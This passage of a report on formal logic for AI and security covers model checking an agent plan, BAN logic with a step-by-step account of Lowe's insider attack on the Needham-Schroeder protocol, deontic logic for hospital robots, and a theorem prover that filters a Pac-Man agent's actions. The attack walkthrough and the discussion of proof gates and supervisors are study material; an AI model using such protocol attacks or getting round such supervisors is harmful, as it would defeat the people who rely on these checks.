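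If N reaches the beacon at 00:51 instead of 00:50, the difference is one minute and the plan works. If N arrives at 00:46, the difference is minus four minutes, which is below the limit, so the plan stops even though N is now closing on the aircraft ahead. A model checker that explored early arrivals would return this run as a counterexample. The printed plan is an illustration, and OASIS may have had another plan for early arrivals, but the fault is typical of those that model checking catches and a reader overlooks. Model checking finds such faults without using the axioms or relying on their completeness.

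The check takes the agent's beliefs as given. If a neural network attached to a camera reported whether a runway was blocked, the engineer would have to decide which reports the model should allow. The engineer could assume that the network is always right, but the result would then hold only as long as it was. Alternatively, the model could allow every combination of reports at every step, whether or not they are accurate. Ten yes-or-no reports give 1,024 combinations per step, so the number of states grows quickly, but the result covers every decision the program could base on the reports. This check could establish that the agent never clears an aircraft to land when it believes the runway is blocked, but it could not rule out a clearance to land on a blocked runway that the network had reported as clear. Only work on the network itself, such as neural-network verification, can address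 that error.

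## Logics of knowledge and belief and a broken authentication protocol

An agent that reasons correctly from a false belief can still clear an aircraft to land on a blocked runway. In computer security, a logic of belief similarly yielded all the desired conclusions about a protocol that an attacker could break.

An authentication protocol is a fixed exchange of messages that lets two parties on a network establish whom they are talking to. Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published two influential ones in 1978. In *A Logic of Authentication*, Burrows, Abadi and Needham (1989) introduced a logic for deriving what the parties to such a protocol may believe after each message. Researchers call it BAN logic, after their initials. According to Paulson's *The Descent of BAN*, the paper set the research agenda for verifying security protocols for nearly a decade.

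### The rules of BAN logic

In BAN logic, "Alice believes X" means that Alice may act as though X is true. Other formulas state that she *sees* X (has received it in a message she can read), that she once *said* X, or that she *controls* X, meaning that others should trust her about it. X is *fresh* if nobody sent it before the current run of the protocol. To make sure a message is fresh, the parties include nonces, random numbers generated for a single run.

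Three rules do most of the work:

- *Message meaning.* If Alice believes that she shares a secret only with Bob, and sees a message combined with that secret, she believes that Bob once said the message. The same holds if she sees a message signed with a key that she believes to be Bob's.
- *Nonce verification.* If Alice believes that Bob once said X and that X is fresh, she believes that Bob believes X.
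- *Jurisdiction.* If Alice believes that Bob believes X and that Bob controls X, she believes X herself.

Nonce verification would fail if the parties said things they didn't believe, so Burrows and colleagues assume that the parties are honest. They allow for hostile outsiders, but state that they don't try to authenticate an untrustworthy party or detect the unauthorised release of secrets.

The rules apply to formulas, but real messages are strings of bits, so an analyst must first "idealise" each message by replacing it with a formula that states what the sender must have believed to send it. The message alone doesn't determine this formula, so the analyst needs to understand the whole protocol.

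### A proof about the Needham-Schroeder protocol

The Needham-Schroeder public-key protocol gives each party a public key, which anyone may use to encrypt messages to that party, and a matching secret key, which only that party has and which decrypts them. A party can also sign a message with the secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the public one. Alice and Bob obtain each other's public keys from a trusted server. Then they exchange three messages:

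1. Alice sends Bob a new nonce, Na, and her name, encrypted with Bob's public key.
2. Bob sends Alice Na and a new nonce of his own, Nb, encrypted with Alice's public key.
3. Alice sends Nb back to Bob, encrypted with Bob's public key.

Only Bob can read the first message, so when Na comes back Alice concludes that Bob is there. Bob draws the same conclusion about Alice when Nb comes back.

The derivation of Alice's belief about Bob's key uses all three rules. The server has signed the statement "this is Bob's public key", so by message meaning Alice believes that the server once said it. If she also believes that the statement is fresh, nonce verification lets her conclude that the server believes it. Since she trusts the server about keys, jurisdiction lets her believe it too. Nothing in the protocol shows that the server's statement is fresh, so Burrows and colleagues had to add this as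 a premise. They acknowledged this weakness, since an intruder could replay an old statement about a key that had since been compromised.

For the three messages between Alice and Bob, they assumed that each party believes its own nonce to be fresh and to be a secret shared only with the other party. They idealised the third message as "Na is a secret shared by Alice and Bob, and Bob believes that Nb is too", with Nb serving as proof of origin. Bob's reasoning then runs as follows:

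1. Bob believes that Nb is a secret he shares only with Alice (premise).
2. He sees the third message, which contains Nb, so by message meaning he believes that Alice said it.
3. He believes that Nb is fresh, and a message with a fresh part is itself fresh. By nonce verification, he believes that Alice believes that Na is a secret she shares with him.

Similar steps, starting from the second message, show that Alice believes that Bob believes Nb is a secret they share. The analysis gave no sign of a problem except with the freshness of the server's statements.

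### Lowe's attack

Six years later, *An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol* (Lowe, 1995) showed how an intruder could impersonate Alice. The intruder, here called Charlie, is an ordinary network user with his own public key. The attack starts when Alice opens a session with Charlie, and it works even if everyone already has the right public keys.

| Step | Sender | Recipient | Contents | Encrypted with the public key of |
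|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice | Charlie | Na, "Alice" | Charlie |
| 2 | Charlie, posing as Alice | Bob | Na, "Alice" | Bob |
| 3 | Bob | Alice, but Charlie intercepts it | Na, Nb | Alice |
| 4 | Charlie | Alice | the same message, which he cannot read | Alice |
| 5 | Alice | Charlie | Nb | Charlie |
| 6 | Charlie, posing as Alice | Bob | Nb | Bob |

Alice follows the protocol. The message she receives at step 4 has exactly the form she expects from Charlie, so she decrypts it and returns Nb to him. Bob then believes that he has a session with Alice. Burrows and colleagues had noted that the parties could use the nonces to authenticate later messages. Lowe points out that if Bob is a bank, Charlie can therefore send him both nonces with a request to transfer £1,000 from Alice's account to Charlie's.

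The attack makes Bob's first premise false, because Nb is not a secret that he shares only with Alice. Bob adopted this premise when he generated Nb, before Alice had received it and before anything in the protocol could have ensured that she would keep it between them. His conclusion is also false, because Alice thinks she shares Na with Charlie and may never have heard of Bob. The idealised third message mentions Bob, although the real one contains only a number.

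Paulson attributes the oversight to the threat model of the time, in which all criminals were outsiders. Charlie is a misbehaving insider, and the derivation did not cover him because Burrows and colleagues had restricted it to honest parties.

### Nessett's objection

Dan Nessett had raised the general problem in 1990 with a deliberately insecure protocol. Alice sends Bob a nonce and a new session key, signed with her secret key but not otherwise encrypted, so anyone with her public key can read the session key. Bob replies with a message encrypted under that session key. Syverson and Cervesato (2001) show line by line in *The Logic of Authentication Protocols* that the rules of BAN logic still imply that both parties believe the key is good for private communication.

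Nessett concluded that the logic had a significant flaw. Burrows, Abadi and Needham replied that their paper dealt with authentication between honest parties, not with secrecy. They blamed the problem on Nessett's premise that Alice believes the session key is good, which is inconsistent with her publishing it. In a passage that Rubin and Honeyman quote, they conceded that the formalism did not reveal the inconsistency, but said it was "not beyond the wit of man to notice".

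Their reply is correct as a defence of the logic, since no logic guarantees its premises. But Syverson had already argued for taking Nessett seriously. He wrote that illustrative counterexamples are obvious by design, and the danger is that someone will use the same form of argument where the error is not obvious. He also asked how an analyst should decide, outside the logic, which premises to accept. Lowe's attack made this a practical problem. The false premise about Nb was of the same kind as Nessett's, and it went unnoticed for 17 years even though people could have spotted it.

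### Knowledge, belief and the runs left out

BAN logic has soundness and completeness results, but they do not connect the parties' beliefs to what an intruder can do. Burrows and colleagues gave a semantics in which each party's state includes a list of the formulas it believes, and this list must be closed under the rules of the logic. They observed that the rules for annotating a protocol with beliefs are then sound, and "just as trivially" complete. Both results are trivial because the rules are built into the semantics.

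Abadi and Tuttle (1991), in *A Semantics for a Logic of Authentication*, set out to supply this connection. They used a version of an *interpreted system*, in which a *global state* describes everything relevant at one moment and contains a *local state* for each party. Bob's local state records his keys and the messages he has sent and received. A *run* is a sequence of global states, and the system is the set of all possible runs. Bob *knows* φ at a given moment if φ is true at every moment, in every run, at which his local state is the same. This is the possible-worlds definition of knowledge from the start of the report, with an explicit rule that the arrows link moments the agent cannot tell apart.

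Under this definition, Bob doesn't know that he is talking to Alice. At the end of Lowe's attack, he has sent and received the same messages as in an honest session, so his local state is the same in both. A monitor that records only one run cannot check what an agent knows, because the definition makes knowledge depend on other runs too.

Abadi and Tuttle found knowledge too strong a condition for their purposes. For any key that Alice and Bob share, there is a possible run in which an attacker happens to guess the key, and Alice cannot distinguish that run from the actual run. She therefore never knows that a key is good. To let her *believe* that a key is good, they assigned each party a set of good runs, those in which its initial assumptions are true at the start. A party believes φ if φ is true at every moment of its good runs that it cannot distinguish from the present.

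This definition excludes Lowe's attack from Bob's good runs. According to Abadi and Tuttle, Nb is a secret shared by Alice and Bob only if nobody else uses it to vouch for a message of their own at any point in the run, including the future. In the run in which Charlie sends the bank his request, Nb was therefore not a shared secret even at the start, so the run is not one of Bob's good runs. Bob's beliefs depend only on runs in which no such robbery happens, even while Charlie is robbing Alice.

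The soundness theorem holds for any choice of good runs, so it holds even when an initial assumption is false. Syverson and Cervesato mention that the published result contained a mistaken assumption, but correcting it would not have exposed the attack either. Abadi and Tuttle thought that their axioms were probably incomplete, gave a valid formula that did not seem provable from them, and wrote that this did not concern them.

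Their model could still have helped someone find the flaw. It includes an environment that can represent attackers, and Syverson and Cervesato say it provides a rigorous way to assess whether assumptions are true. But an analyst would have to search the runs for one in which the assumption fails, and proving the axioms sound does not involve that search.

### How model checking found and repaired the flaw

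A model checker performs that search automatically. In *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR*, Lowe described the protocol in CSP, a notation for processes that communicate with each other. The tool FDR tests whether a specification permits everything a CSP system can do. A suitable specification here is the safety property that Bob never completes a session that appears to be with Alice unless Alice has taken part in a session with him.

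The result depends on what the intruder can do. In Lowe's account of the attack, the intruder can intercept any message, replay messages he can't read, and compose new ones from nonces he has invented or learned. He cannot guess a nonce or break the encryption. Most importantly, he is a user of the network, so others may start sessions with him. The attack then takes only six messages, and a tool that tries all the possibilities will find it even if no one has suspected Bob's premise.

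The repair adds Bob's name to the second message. At step 4 of the attack, Alice then receives a message naming Bob when she expects one naming Charlie, so she does not reply. FDR found no attack on the repaired protocol in a small system, and Lowe proved by hand that if the small system is secure, so is a system of any size. This proof is necessary because model checking covers only the finite model the tool explored.

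The repair removes the runs that misled Bob. If Alice is honest and nobody can guess nonces or break the encryption, then in every run where Bob completes a session, Alice meant to talk to him. Within the model, Bob now knows this, whereas before he believed it on the basis of an assumption.

Even so, the model may omit something that matters. Paulson describes a protocol for signing contracts in which a trusted third party, Clarence, keeps evidence that both sides took part. Alice can cheat by reusing a session identifier after Clarence has erased the records of its first use. The attack fails in a model that gives Clarence unlimited storage. In reality he would probably keep a full audit trail, mostly offline, so whether the attack succeeds depends on the exact procedure for resolving disputes.

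### What the logic did contribute

BAN logic was most useful when a derivation failed. In a remote procedure call protocol from the Andrew computing system, the server sends the client a new session key in the last of four messages. Burrows and colleagues could derive that the client believes the server once said the key was good, but not that the server still believes it, because nothing in the message is fresh to the client. An intruder could therefore replay an old message and make the client accept a compromised key. Adding the client's nonce to the message fixes this, although the protocol was no longer in use by then.

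Burrows and colleagues also examined a draft of X.509, an international standard for signed communication, and found two weaknesses, one while idealising the messages and the other during the derivation. The draft suggested that in the three-message version the recipient need not check the timestamp on the first message. Without this check, the derivation shows only that Alice "once said" the message, not that she said it recently, and they described how an intruder could exploit this. The intruder replays one of Alice's old messages to Bob, gets Alice to start a session with the intruder, and has her sign the nonce that Bob is waiting for. They proposed putting Bob's name in the last message to prevent this.

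This attack and its remedy are strikingly similar to Lowe's. The same three people described this insider attack in the paper where they overlooked the one on Needham-Schroeder. Their X.509 derivation was missing a premise about freshness, which made them look for an attack. The Needham-Schroeder derivation would have been missing a premise about secrecy, but they had already assumed it.

Successful derivations were less reliable. Burrows and colleagues concluded that one nonce in a protocol by Dave Otway and Owen Rees did not need to be encrypted. Paulson reports that in the simplified version, an intruder could pose as Bob to Alice while Bob was absent. He adds that the logic ignored unencrypted information, so it could "verify" any protocol that broadcast its session key openly.

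Soundness, completeness and decidability results contributed little to these gains. Analysts found the faults because the notation required them to write down every assumption, and Paulson thought it pointless to build automatic provers for BAN logic when the proofs were so easy to write by hand. Later logicians extended the approach to secrecy. Jacobs and Hasuo (2007), for example, developed a sound logic in the style of BAN with operators for both time and knowledge, and used a theorem prover to apply it to the Needham-Schroeder protocol and Lowe's repaired version, though the attack was already well known by then.

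### Agents that know every consequence

If Bob knows φ, and φ logically implies ψ, then ψ is true wherever φ is, so Bob knows ψ too. He also knows every valid formula. Logicians call this *logical omniscience*, and it follows from the definition of knowledge regardless of Bob's computing power.

Defining belief as whatever is true at every moment an agent cannot distinguish from the present causes particular trouble in cryptography. Suppose Bob holds an encrypted message that he cannot read. In Abadi and Tuttle's model, his local state includes the message's contents, so the contents are the same at every moment he cannot distinguish from the present. He would therefore believe that the message has those contents. To prevent this, Abadi and Tuttle blank out unreadable messages before comparing local states. This solves the problem for encryption, but agents in the model still believe everything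 that follows from their other beliefs.

The definition also gives an odd result when an agent discovers a mistake. If Bob's evidence rules out all of his good runs, there are no moments he considers possible. Every formula is then vacuously true at all such moments, so he believes everything, including contradictions. Abadi and Tuttle called this behaviour strange in a closely related definition and proposed a modification under which such an agent believes only what it knows.

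The original BAN logic avoided omniscience by limiting beliefs to those that a few easy rules can produce. Burrows and colleagues wanted to show that honest parties could reach their conclusions with realistic computing resources. They warned that the same limit would be harmful in an analysis of secrecy, where the guarantee should hold even against intruders with powerful methods. Overestimating an attacker's reasoning is cautious, but doing the same for an agent that has to notice a danger is risky, because the agent may never act on a fact that follows from its information.

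### The belief axioms and language models

Rubin and Honeyman list the standard KD45 axioms for belief, which Rao and Georgeff also used. These axioms require an agent's beliefs to be consistent and closed under implication, and they require the agent to be right about what it believes. Whether a language model meets these requirements depends on what counts as a belief.

One option is to apply the definition of knowledge from interpreted systems, treating the model's weights and the text it is processing as its local state. The model then "knows" whatever is true in every global state compatible with that local state. Consistency and closure hold whatever the model writes, so no experiment could refute them, and they cannot be used to predict its output.

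The axioms become testable if "the model believes φ" means that the model agrees with φ when asked, or that a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations, labels φ as true. Closure under implication is clearly too strong if belief means agreement. An agent with closed beliefs would already believe the answer to every question its beliefs settle, so it would gain nothing from working through such a question before answering. Language models often do gain from this, so their immediate answers are not closed. Consistency can also fail, because a model may accept a statement in one wording and reject it in another.

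Measuring how often this happens is hard because a model's confidence comes in degrees. Suppose a tester counts a statement as believed if the model gives it a probability of at least 90%. If two independent statements each have a probability of 90%, their conjunction has a probability of 81%, so the model counts as believing each statement but not both together. This violates the rule in BAN logic that a party who believes X and believes Y believes them jointly, even though the probabilities are coherent. A fairer test is whether the model ever gives a statement a higher probability than one of its consequences, which coherent probabilities never allow.

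A model could pass such tests and still be wrong. Bob's beliefs were consistent throughout Lowe's attack, and he reasoned correctly from them.

Researchers have checked epistemic properties of experimental agents that contain neural networks, but no developer appears to have published an epistemic specification that governs a deployed learned system. One example would be "delete a file only if you know that a backup exists". To enforce this literally, an engineer would need a model of all the runs the agent cannot tell apart. In practice, the engineer would more likely require a confirmation from the backup server, which is an ordinary condition on the log, and would have to trust the server to be right.

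Secure network connections are perhaps the closest thing to a counterexample. Language-model agents use the same security protocols as web browsers, and a server that cannot authenticate an agent may refuse its request, which constrains the agent. Logicians have also studied these protocols. Paulson mentions a 1997 proof about the Secure Sockets Layer, then the usual protocol for web browsers, in a belief logic that required long lists of the facts that held at each step. But the protocol was already in use, and the server's refusal depends on cryptography and the server's program, not on the soundness of a belief logic.

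## Standard deontic logic and the hospital robots

The BAN derivations assumed that the parties to a protocol follow its rules. Deontic logic has to allow for agents that don't, because a duty can exist even when no one fulfils it. In 2005 Konstantine Arkoudas, Selmer Bringsjord and Paul Bello proposed that hospital robots act only when a proof in a deontic logic shows that the action is permissible. Logicians have since cited the proposal to explain why completeness theorems for logics of obligation matter to AI.

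### An axiom system for duties

The usual starting point is standard deontic logic (SDL). Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006) present it in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, a fuller account of the proposal. They use the axioms and rules of the core system K, including the distribution axiom O(φ → ψ) → (Oφ → Oψ), and add axiom D, Oφ → ¬O¬φ. Under D, if something is obligatory, its opposite is not obligatory. Something is permitted if its opposite is not obligatory.

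In models of SDL, every world has an arrow to at least one ideal world. Axiom D is sound for these models because if φ holds at every ideal world and at least one exists, ¬φ cannot hold at all of them. The completeness proof for SDL adds one step to the proof for K, using axiom D to show that everything obligatory at a world is jointly consistent, so at least one ideal world exists. SDL is decidable for the same reason as K.

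### Chisholm's four sentences

In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm described a situation that SDL cannot represent. Bringsjord and colleagues retell it with a surgeon called Jones. Let *s* stand for "Jones performs the life-saving surgery" and *t* for "Jones tells the patient that he will perform it".

1. O*s*. Jones ought to operate.
2. O(*s* → *t*). It ought to be that if he operates, he tells the patient.
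3. ¬*s* → O¬*t*. If he does not operate, he ought not to tell the patient that he will.
4. ¬*s*. He does not operate.

A contradiction follows in four steps:

5. O*s* → O*t*, from line 2 by the distribution axiom.
6. O*t*, from lines 1 and 5.
7. O¬*t*, from lines 3 and 4.
8. ¬O¬*t*, from line 6 by axiom D, which contradicts line 7.

Line 3 is a *contrary-to-duty obligation*, a duty that applies only once someone has broken another duty. Such duties are common. For example, a driver who has caused an accident must stop, and a company that has leaked data must report the leak.

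All three guarantees hold here. Because SDL is sound, the derivation shows that no model makes all four sentences true. As the arrows show, lines 1 and 2 put *t* in every ideal world, while lines 3 and 4 put ¬*t* in every ideal world, so no ideal world can exist. Because SDL is complete, a proof of the contradiction had to exist, and because SDL is decidable, a program can always find it. But the four sentences describe something that could happen in any hospital. SDL's models only divide worlds into ideal and not ideal, so they cannot represent the best course for someone who has already violated an obligation.

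For a robot, this would be a more serious problem than an awkward translation, because every formula follows from a contradiction. After one colleague's lapse, a robot that may do whatever it can prove permissible could prove that any action is permissible. Dropping axiom D avoids the contradiction, but then no arrows lead out of Jones's world, which makes every action there obligatory and none permitted.

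Translating the sentences differently does not help much. If line 2 becomes *s* → O*t*, it follows from line 4, since a conditional with a false first part is true. If line 3 becomes O(¬*s* → ¬*t*), it follows from line 1. In English, none of the sentences follows from the others, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* lists this independence among the conditions a good formalisation should meet.

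### Ranking worlds and modelling choices

One family of repairs replaces O with a conditional operator. *Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL* (2023) gives the usual definition, which ranks worlds from better to worse. O(ψ/φ), read as "given φ, it ought to be that ψ", is true if all the best φ-worlds are ψ-worlds.

Suppose the best worlds are those where Jones operates and tells the patient, the next best are those where he does neither, and the worst are those where he does only one. Then he ought to operate. He ought to tell the patient given that he operates, and he ought to keep quiet given that he doesn't. These three obligations are together consistent with his not operating.

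The price is a familiar form of inference. From "given that he doesn't operate, he ought not to tell" and "he doesn't operate", it no longer follows that he ought not to tell, full stop. The unconditional duty to tell still holds, because he tells the patient in the best worlds overall. A robot using this logic therefore needs a further rule for deciding which facts to treat as settled before it asks what to do. It also needs somebody to supply the ranking. (Defeasible logics, in which one rule can override another, are a different way out, and a later experiment with a Pac-Man agent uses one.)

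SDL also has no agents or actions. The philosopher John Horty's logic, published in 2001, builds on "seeing to it that", or *stit*, logic to add both. Time branches into possible histories, as in Rao and Georgeff's trees, and an action is the set of histories that remain possible once the agent takes it. An agent sees to it that φ if φ holds on every history its action leaves possible. Each history has a numerical value. One action dominates another if it leads to better results whatever the other agents do, and an action is optimal if no other action dominates it. The agent ought to see to it that φ if every optimal action guarantees φ.

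*A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2020) shows how this handles a broken duty. A car can stay behind a slower one or overtake in the opposite lane and risk a head-on collision. Every history in which it stays is better, so it ought to stay. If it pulls out anyway, the histories in which it stayed are no longer available. In the best of those that remain, it returns to its lane, so now it ought to return. The two duties don't conflict because they hold at different moments.

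This works less well for Jones, who has to tell the patient before the operation. When he has to speak, he can still operate, so his later failure has not yet removed any histories.

Horty's logic also gives implausible results when an agent lacks relevant information. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2019), in *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts*, discuss his example of a coin hidden on a table. A correct bet on heads or tails wins €10, a wrong one wins nothing, and not betting wins €5. The optimal action is to bet on whichever side is showing. Since this means betting in either case, the agent knows that it ought to gamble, even though it may win nothing. They add a second, subjective "ought", which compares each action across all the situations the agent cannot tell apart. None of the three actions then dominates the others, so the agent has no subjective duty to gamble. If not betting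 also won €10, the agent would have a subjective duty not to bet.

### Two robots in an intensive care unit

Arkoudas, Bringsjord and Bello set their example in 2020. Robot R1 looks after a patient on life support, and robot R2 looks after a patient in severe pain who needs very expensive medication. R1 could end the life support to obtain organs for five other people, and R2 could delay the medication to save money. The best outcome is that neither happens.

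Human overseers choose an ethical code, engineers formalise it, and each robot may perform only actions it can prove permissible under the code. The logic is Yuko Murakami's axiomatisation of Horty's deontic logic, which she had also shown to be decidable. Arkoudas and his colleagues programmed a natural deduction system for it in the proof environment Athena. In this system, proofs are built from suppositions, as a mathematician would write them. They wanted proofs that overseers could read in English.

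They compared four codes by asking whether each one implies the best outcome:

| Code | Duty of R1 | Duty of R2 | Best outcome provable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh | end life support | none stated | no |
| Harsh, extended | end life support | delay medication | no |
| Benevolent | none stated | do not delay medication | no |
| Benevolent, extended | do not end life support | do not delay medication | yes |

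The proof succeeds with the extended benevolent code, under which R1 ought not to end life support and R2 ought not to delay the medication. The robots do what they ought, so neither harm occurs and the best outcome follows.

The middle step is an assumption, and the safety guarantee depends mostly on it. Bringsjord and colleagues state it only for "stringent" obligations: if a robot ought to see to it that it ought to see to it that φ, then it does see to it that φ. This restriction has no effect in Horty's semantics. An agent's obligations at a given moment do not depend on which action it then takes, so every available action guarantees that the obligation exists, which makes every obligation stringent. The assumption therefore amounts to saying that R1 and R2 never break a rule. Bringsjord and colleagues liken it to a theorem of ordinary modal logic, but it is not valid in Horty's semantics,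 because agents there can choose suboptimal actions.

Their main argument for proofs is that software can pass every test and still fail the next time. That is true, and a proof can cover cases that nobody tested. But the proof assumes that R1 does what it ought to do, and that is what would be in doubt if R1 ran on a learned controller.

A gate that blocked any action not proved permissible could partly justify the premise, if its logic were sound. Because it could only block actions, it could keep R1 from switching off the life support but could not make R2 bring the medication.

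Bringsjord and colleagues report a working software implementation of the example, but the hospital was imaginary and no robot ran the system. By 2015 Bringsjord's laboratory was using a richer calculus to control an agent in a simulated environment. Decidability did not make the original system automatic. In a set of slides on the same example, *Powerful, Immoral Robots Loom ... Logic to the Rescue!*, Bringsjord (2006) writes that people have to help with the reasoning "because machines are such dim reasoners".

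Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2015) automated the check in *Automated Reasoning for Robot Ethics*. They rewrote the hospital robot example in SDL, translated it into a description logic (a decidable language for defining and relating concepts), and gave it to the theorem prover Hyper. A code ensures the best outcome if it is inconsistent with any ideal world lacking that outcome. Hyper showed this for the extended benevolent code in 2.596 seconds, and Pellet, another reasoner, took 2.548 seconds.

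The version in standard deontic logic does not assume that the robots obey, but it also proves less. If the best outcome holds in every ideal world, then it *ought* to come about, but whether it does depends on what the robots do.

Furbach and colleagues also suggest using the prover to find contradictions in large sets of rules, and here decidability has a clear practical use. If a hospital adopted both extended codes, R2 would have to delay the medication and not delay it, and a decision procedure would always expose such a clash before anyone switched a robot on. (Access-policy languages such as Cedar settle some clashes in advance by letting a "forbid" rule override any "permit" rule.)

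Bringsjord and colleagues knew that their method did not cover broken duties. They derived Chisholm's contradiction themselves, conceded that people working alongside robots would sometimes fail to meet their obligations, and said they were trying to mechanise logics that could handle such failures.

### What completeness proofs are said to be for

Later logicians have taken the hospital robots as evidence of a practical need. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen place their 2019 logic in the tradition of Arkoudas and his colleagues, and hope that its soundness and completeness will "give some background to new developments in the mechanization of deontic logic". In their next paper, *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (2021), they go further, calling their soundness, completeness and decidability results significant for research that aims to "help in the testing of ethical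 behavior of AI".

The requirement of completeness has certainly influenced the design of the logics, though in this example it changed a logic and not a machine. Horty's solution to the coin puzzles classifies actions into types, so that betting heads is the same type of action whichever way the coin lies. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen avoid types partly because one of the constraints that types bring would require infinitely many axioms. In 2019 it was still an open problem whether a finite axiomatisation exists if the language can mention the types directly.

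The 2021 logic defines another "ought", based on what the agent believes. In an example from the film *The Verdict*, a hospital chart wrongly indicates that a patient has not eaten for at least eight hours. The patient had a full meal an hour before admission, which makes the anaesthetic deadly. The anaesthetist trusts the chart, gives the anaesthetic, and the patient dies. In this logic she did what she ought to have done given her beliefs, which seems right as an account of blame. But that result would be little help to an engineer who wanted a robot to avoid killing the patient, since no completeness theorem can correct the chart.

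Some work of this kind is motivated by law rather than AI. Rong and Ding (2025), in *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems*, prove soundness, completeness and decidability for a logic of agency with "next" and "until". Their stated motive is to analyse legal concepts such as a lasting duty or the power to change someone's rights. A typical application is a borrower who must pay interest every year until the loan is repaid. Their completeness proof compresses an infinite model into a finite one, which also yields decidability, but a decision procedure can still be slow. For a closely related logic without duties, Rong and Ding cite a proof that testing satisfiability is complete for doubly exponential time, the same worst case as for Rao and Georgeff's logic built on CTL*.

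### Giving up decidability on purpose

A designer might prefer a more expressive language and better software if worst-case guarantees are so little help in predicting actual running times. Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre (2019) take this view in *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning*. Their framework, LogiKEy, uses classical higher-order logic, which is undecidable and can quantify over properties as well as things.

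LogiKEy defines deontic operators by their truth conditions in classical logic, rather than implementing each deontic logic separately. For example, O(φ ∧ ψ) becomes the statement that φ and ψ are both true at every world *v* that an arrow reaches from the present one. Existing theorem provers can then search for a proof while model finders look for a counterexample. A user who runs into Chisholm's contradiction can replace SDL with a conditional logic and rerun the same ethical theory on top of it. Being able to switch logics is useful because nobody has settled which deontic logic is right.

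Benzmüller and colleagues point out that the loss of decidability is limited, because formulas translated from a logic like SDL fall into a decidable part of higher-order logic, and the provers use specialised tools for such parts. Their case studies cover European data-protection law, which has contrary-to-duty rules, and an ethical theory by the philosopher Alan Gewirth. They conclude from these studies that undecidability often does not hinder efficient experimentation.

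That conclusion applies to people designing rules, who can wait, rephrase a question or give up. LogiKEy is intended for a more demanding use, in which an AI planner, possibly a learned one, proposes actions and an ethical reasoner assesses the critical ones before they happen. If the prover has found neither a proof nor a counterexample by the time a decision is due, the system needs a default. Refusing is the cautious default when the proposed action is ending life support, but not when it is delivering pain relief. As at Sydney, decidability alone would not guarantee an answer in time.

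The strongest point in LogiKEy's favour is that Chisholm's paradox arose in SDL, which is sound, complete and decidable. LogiKEy addresses that kind of failure by letting users try out alternative logics, which a decision procedure for SDL does not do.

### Recidivism scores, loans and driving rules

Some researchers have applied deontic logic to existing systems. *Deontic Temporal Logic for Formal Verification of AI Ethics* (Priya and Rao, 2025) combines obligation with temporal operators to define ethical requirements for AI systems. *Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) describes an evaluation of the method that used automated theorem proving to check properties including fairness and explainability. The systems evaluated were loan-prediction systems and COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend.

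COMPAS is the sort of system this inquiry needs because it has affected real people, but the logic plays a limited part in judging it. A theorem prover cannot determine from a list of risk scores whether they are fair. Somebody has to define fairness, measure how the tool treats different groups and express the result as a formula. Given "it ought always to be fair" and "it was not fair", the prover can find the violation in one step. Drechsler and Plump mention no resulting change to COMPAS or the loan systems. Outside analysts could find a fault in a commercial product, but only its owner or a customer could act on it.

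Drechsler and Plump stress the same dependence in their own proposal, which ranks ethical properties by priority and picks the action that does better at the highest level where the candidates differ. It chooses a lie that protects a life because life has priority 100 and truthfulness 50. The program is short and written in C, partly to show that the idea needs no theorem prover. It takes facts such as "this action violates autonomy" as given, so if another component misclassifies manipulation as honest advice, the program will make a bad choice even though its reasoning is correct.

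Researchers have also written deontic rules for at least one ongoing project, a study of mental health based on people's financial data. *A Computational Ethical Framework for Financial Digital Phenotyping for Mental Health* (2026) describes how they identified ethical problems through their institution's ethics review and a data-protection assessment, wrote the resulting requirements in deontic temporal logic, and compiled them into constraints that software can check. If such a constraint has ever stopped an improper use of data, that would count as enforcement, at least in a research setting. But the requirements came from the reviews and existing law, not from a theorem about the logic.

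Driving rules are a more demanding application of deontic logic. Intel's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of rules for self-driving cars, meant to prevent accidents if every car follows them. It obliges cars to avoid aggressive driving but permits them to drive assertively. Intel expressed RSS in equations of motion, which makes it hard to work out what the duties and permissions together imply.

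Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, translated part of RSS into Horty's logic and derived its consequences, one of which is that the rules allow a car to facilitate an accident. This finding identifies a problem in an industrial proposal. It depends on soundness, since an invalid derivation would have shown nothing about RSS, but it did not require completeness or decidability. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas conclude that RSS needs further refinement, but they do not claim that their finding led Intel to revise the rules or changed how any car drives.

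They also built the first model checker for Horty's logic and ran it on a highway-driving controller from the research literature. Given a model of the controller with a numerical value for each course of events, the checker determines whether the car has a given obligation. The answer depends on those values, so if a designer valued speed above distance, the checker could correctly report that the car has an obligation to drive too close to other cars.

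An agent can have an obligation without meeting it, and a learned controller may neither have the obligation nor meet it. In *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas address this problem for agents trained by trial and error. They use a new deontic logic based on expected value to determine at design time what an agent ought to do, where its learned policy conflicts with that, and how to modify the policy to remove the conflict. Applying this method to an agent in service would let deontic analysis constrain a deployed learned system, but so far the method is used only in research.

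## A deontic theorem prover supervising a Pac-Man agent

The hospital robots were imaginary, but in 2021 Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues at the Vienna University of Technology used a deontic logic to supervise a real learned agent, though only in the video game Pac-Man. Their paper, *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, describes how they connected a theorem prover to the agent. Before each move, the prover works out which actions would break a rule, and a filter removes them.

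The agent learned the game by reinforcement learning. It tried actions, received rewards, and gradually estimated how much reward each action would bring in each situation. Its *policy*, or rule for choosing, is to take the action with the highest estimate. Pac-Man moves through a maze of 20 by 11 cells, earning 10 points for each of 97 food pellets and losing a point at every step. Clearing the maze earns 500 points, and running into one of the two ghosts loses 500 and ends the game. But when Pac-Man eats one of the two power pellets, the ghosts become "scared" for a while, and he can eat them for 200 points each.

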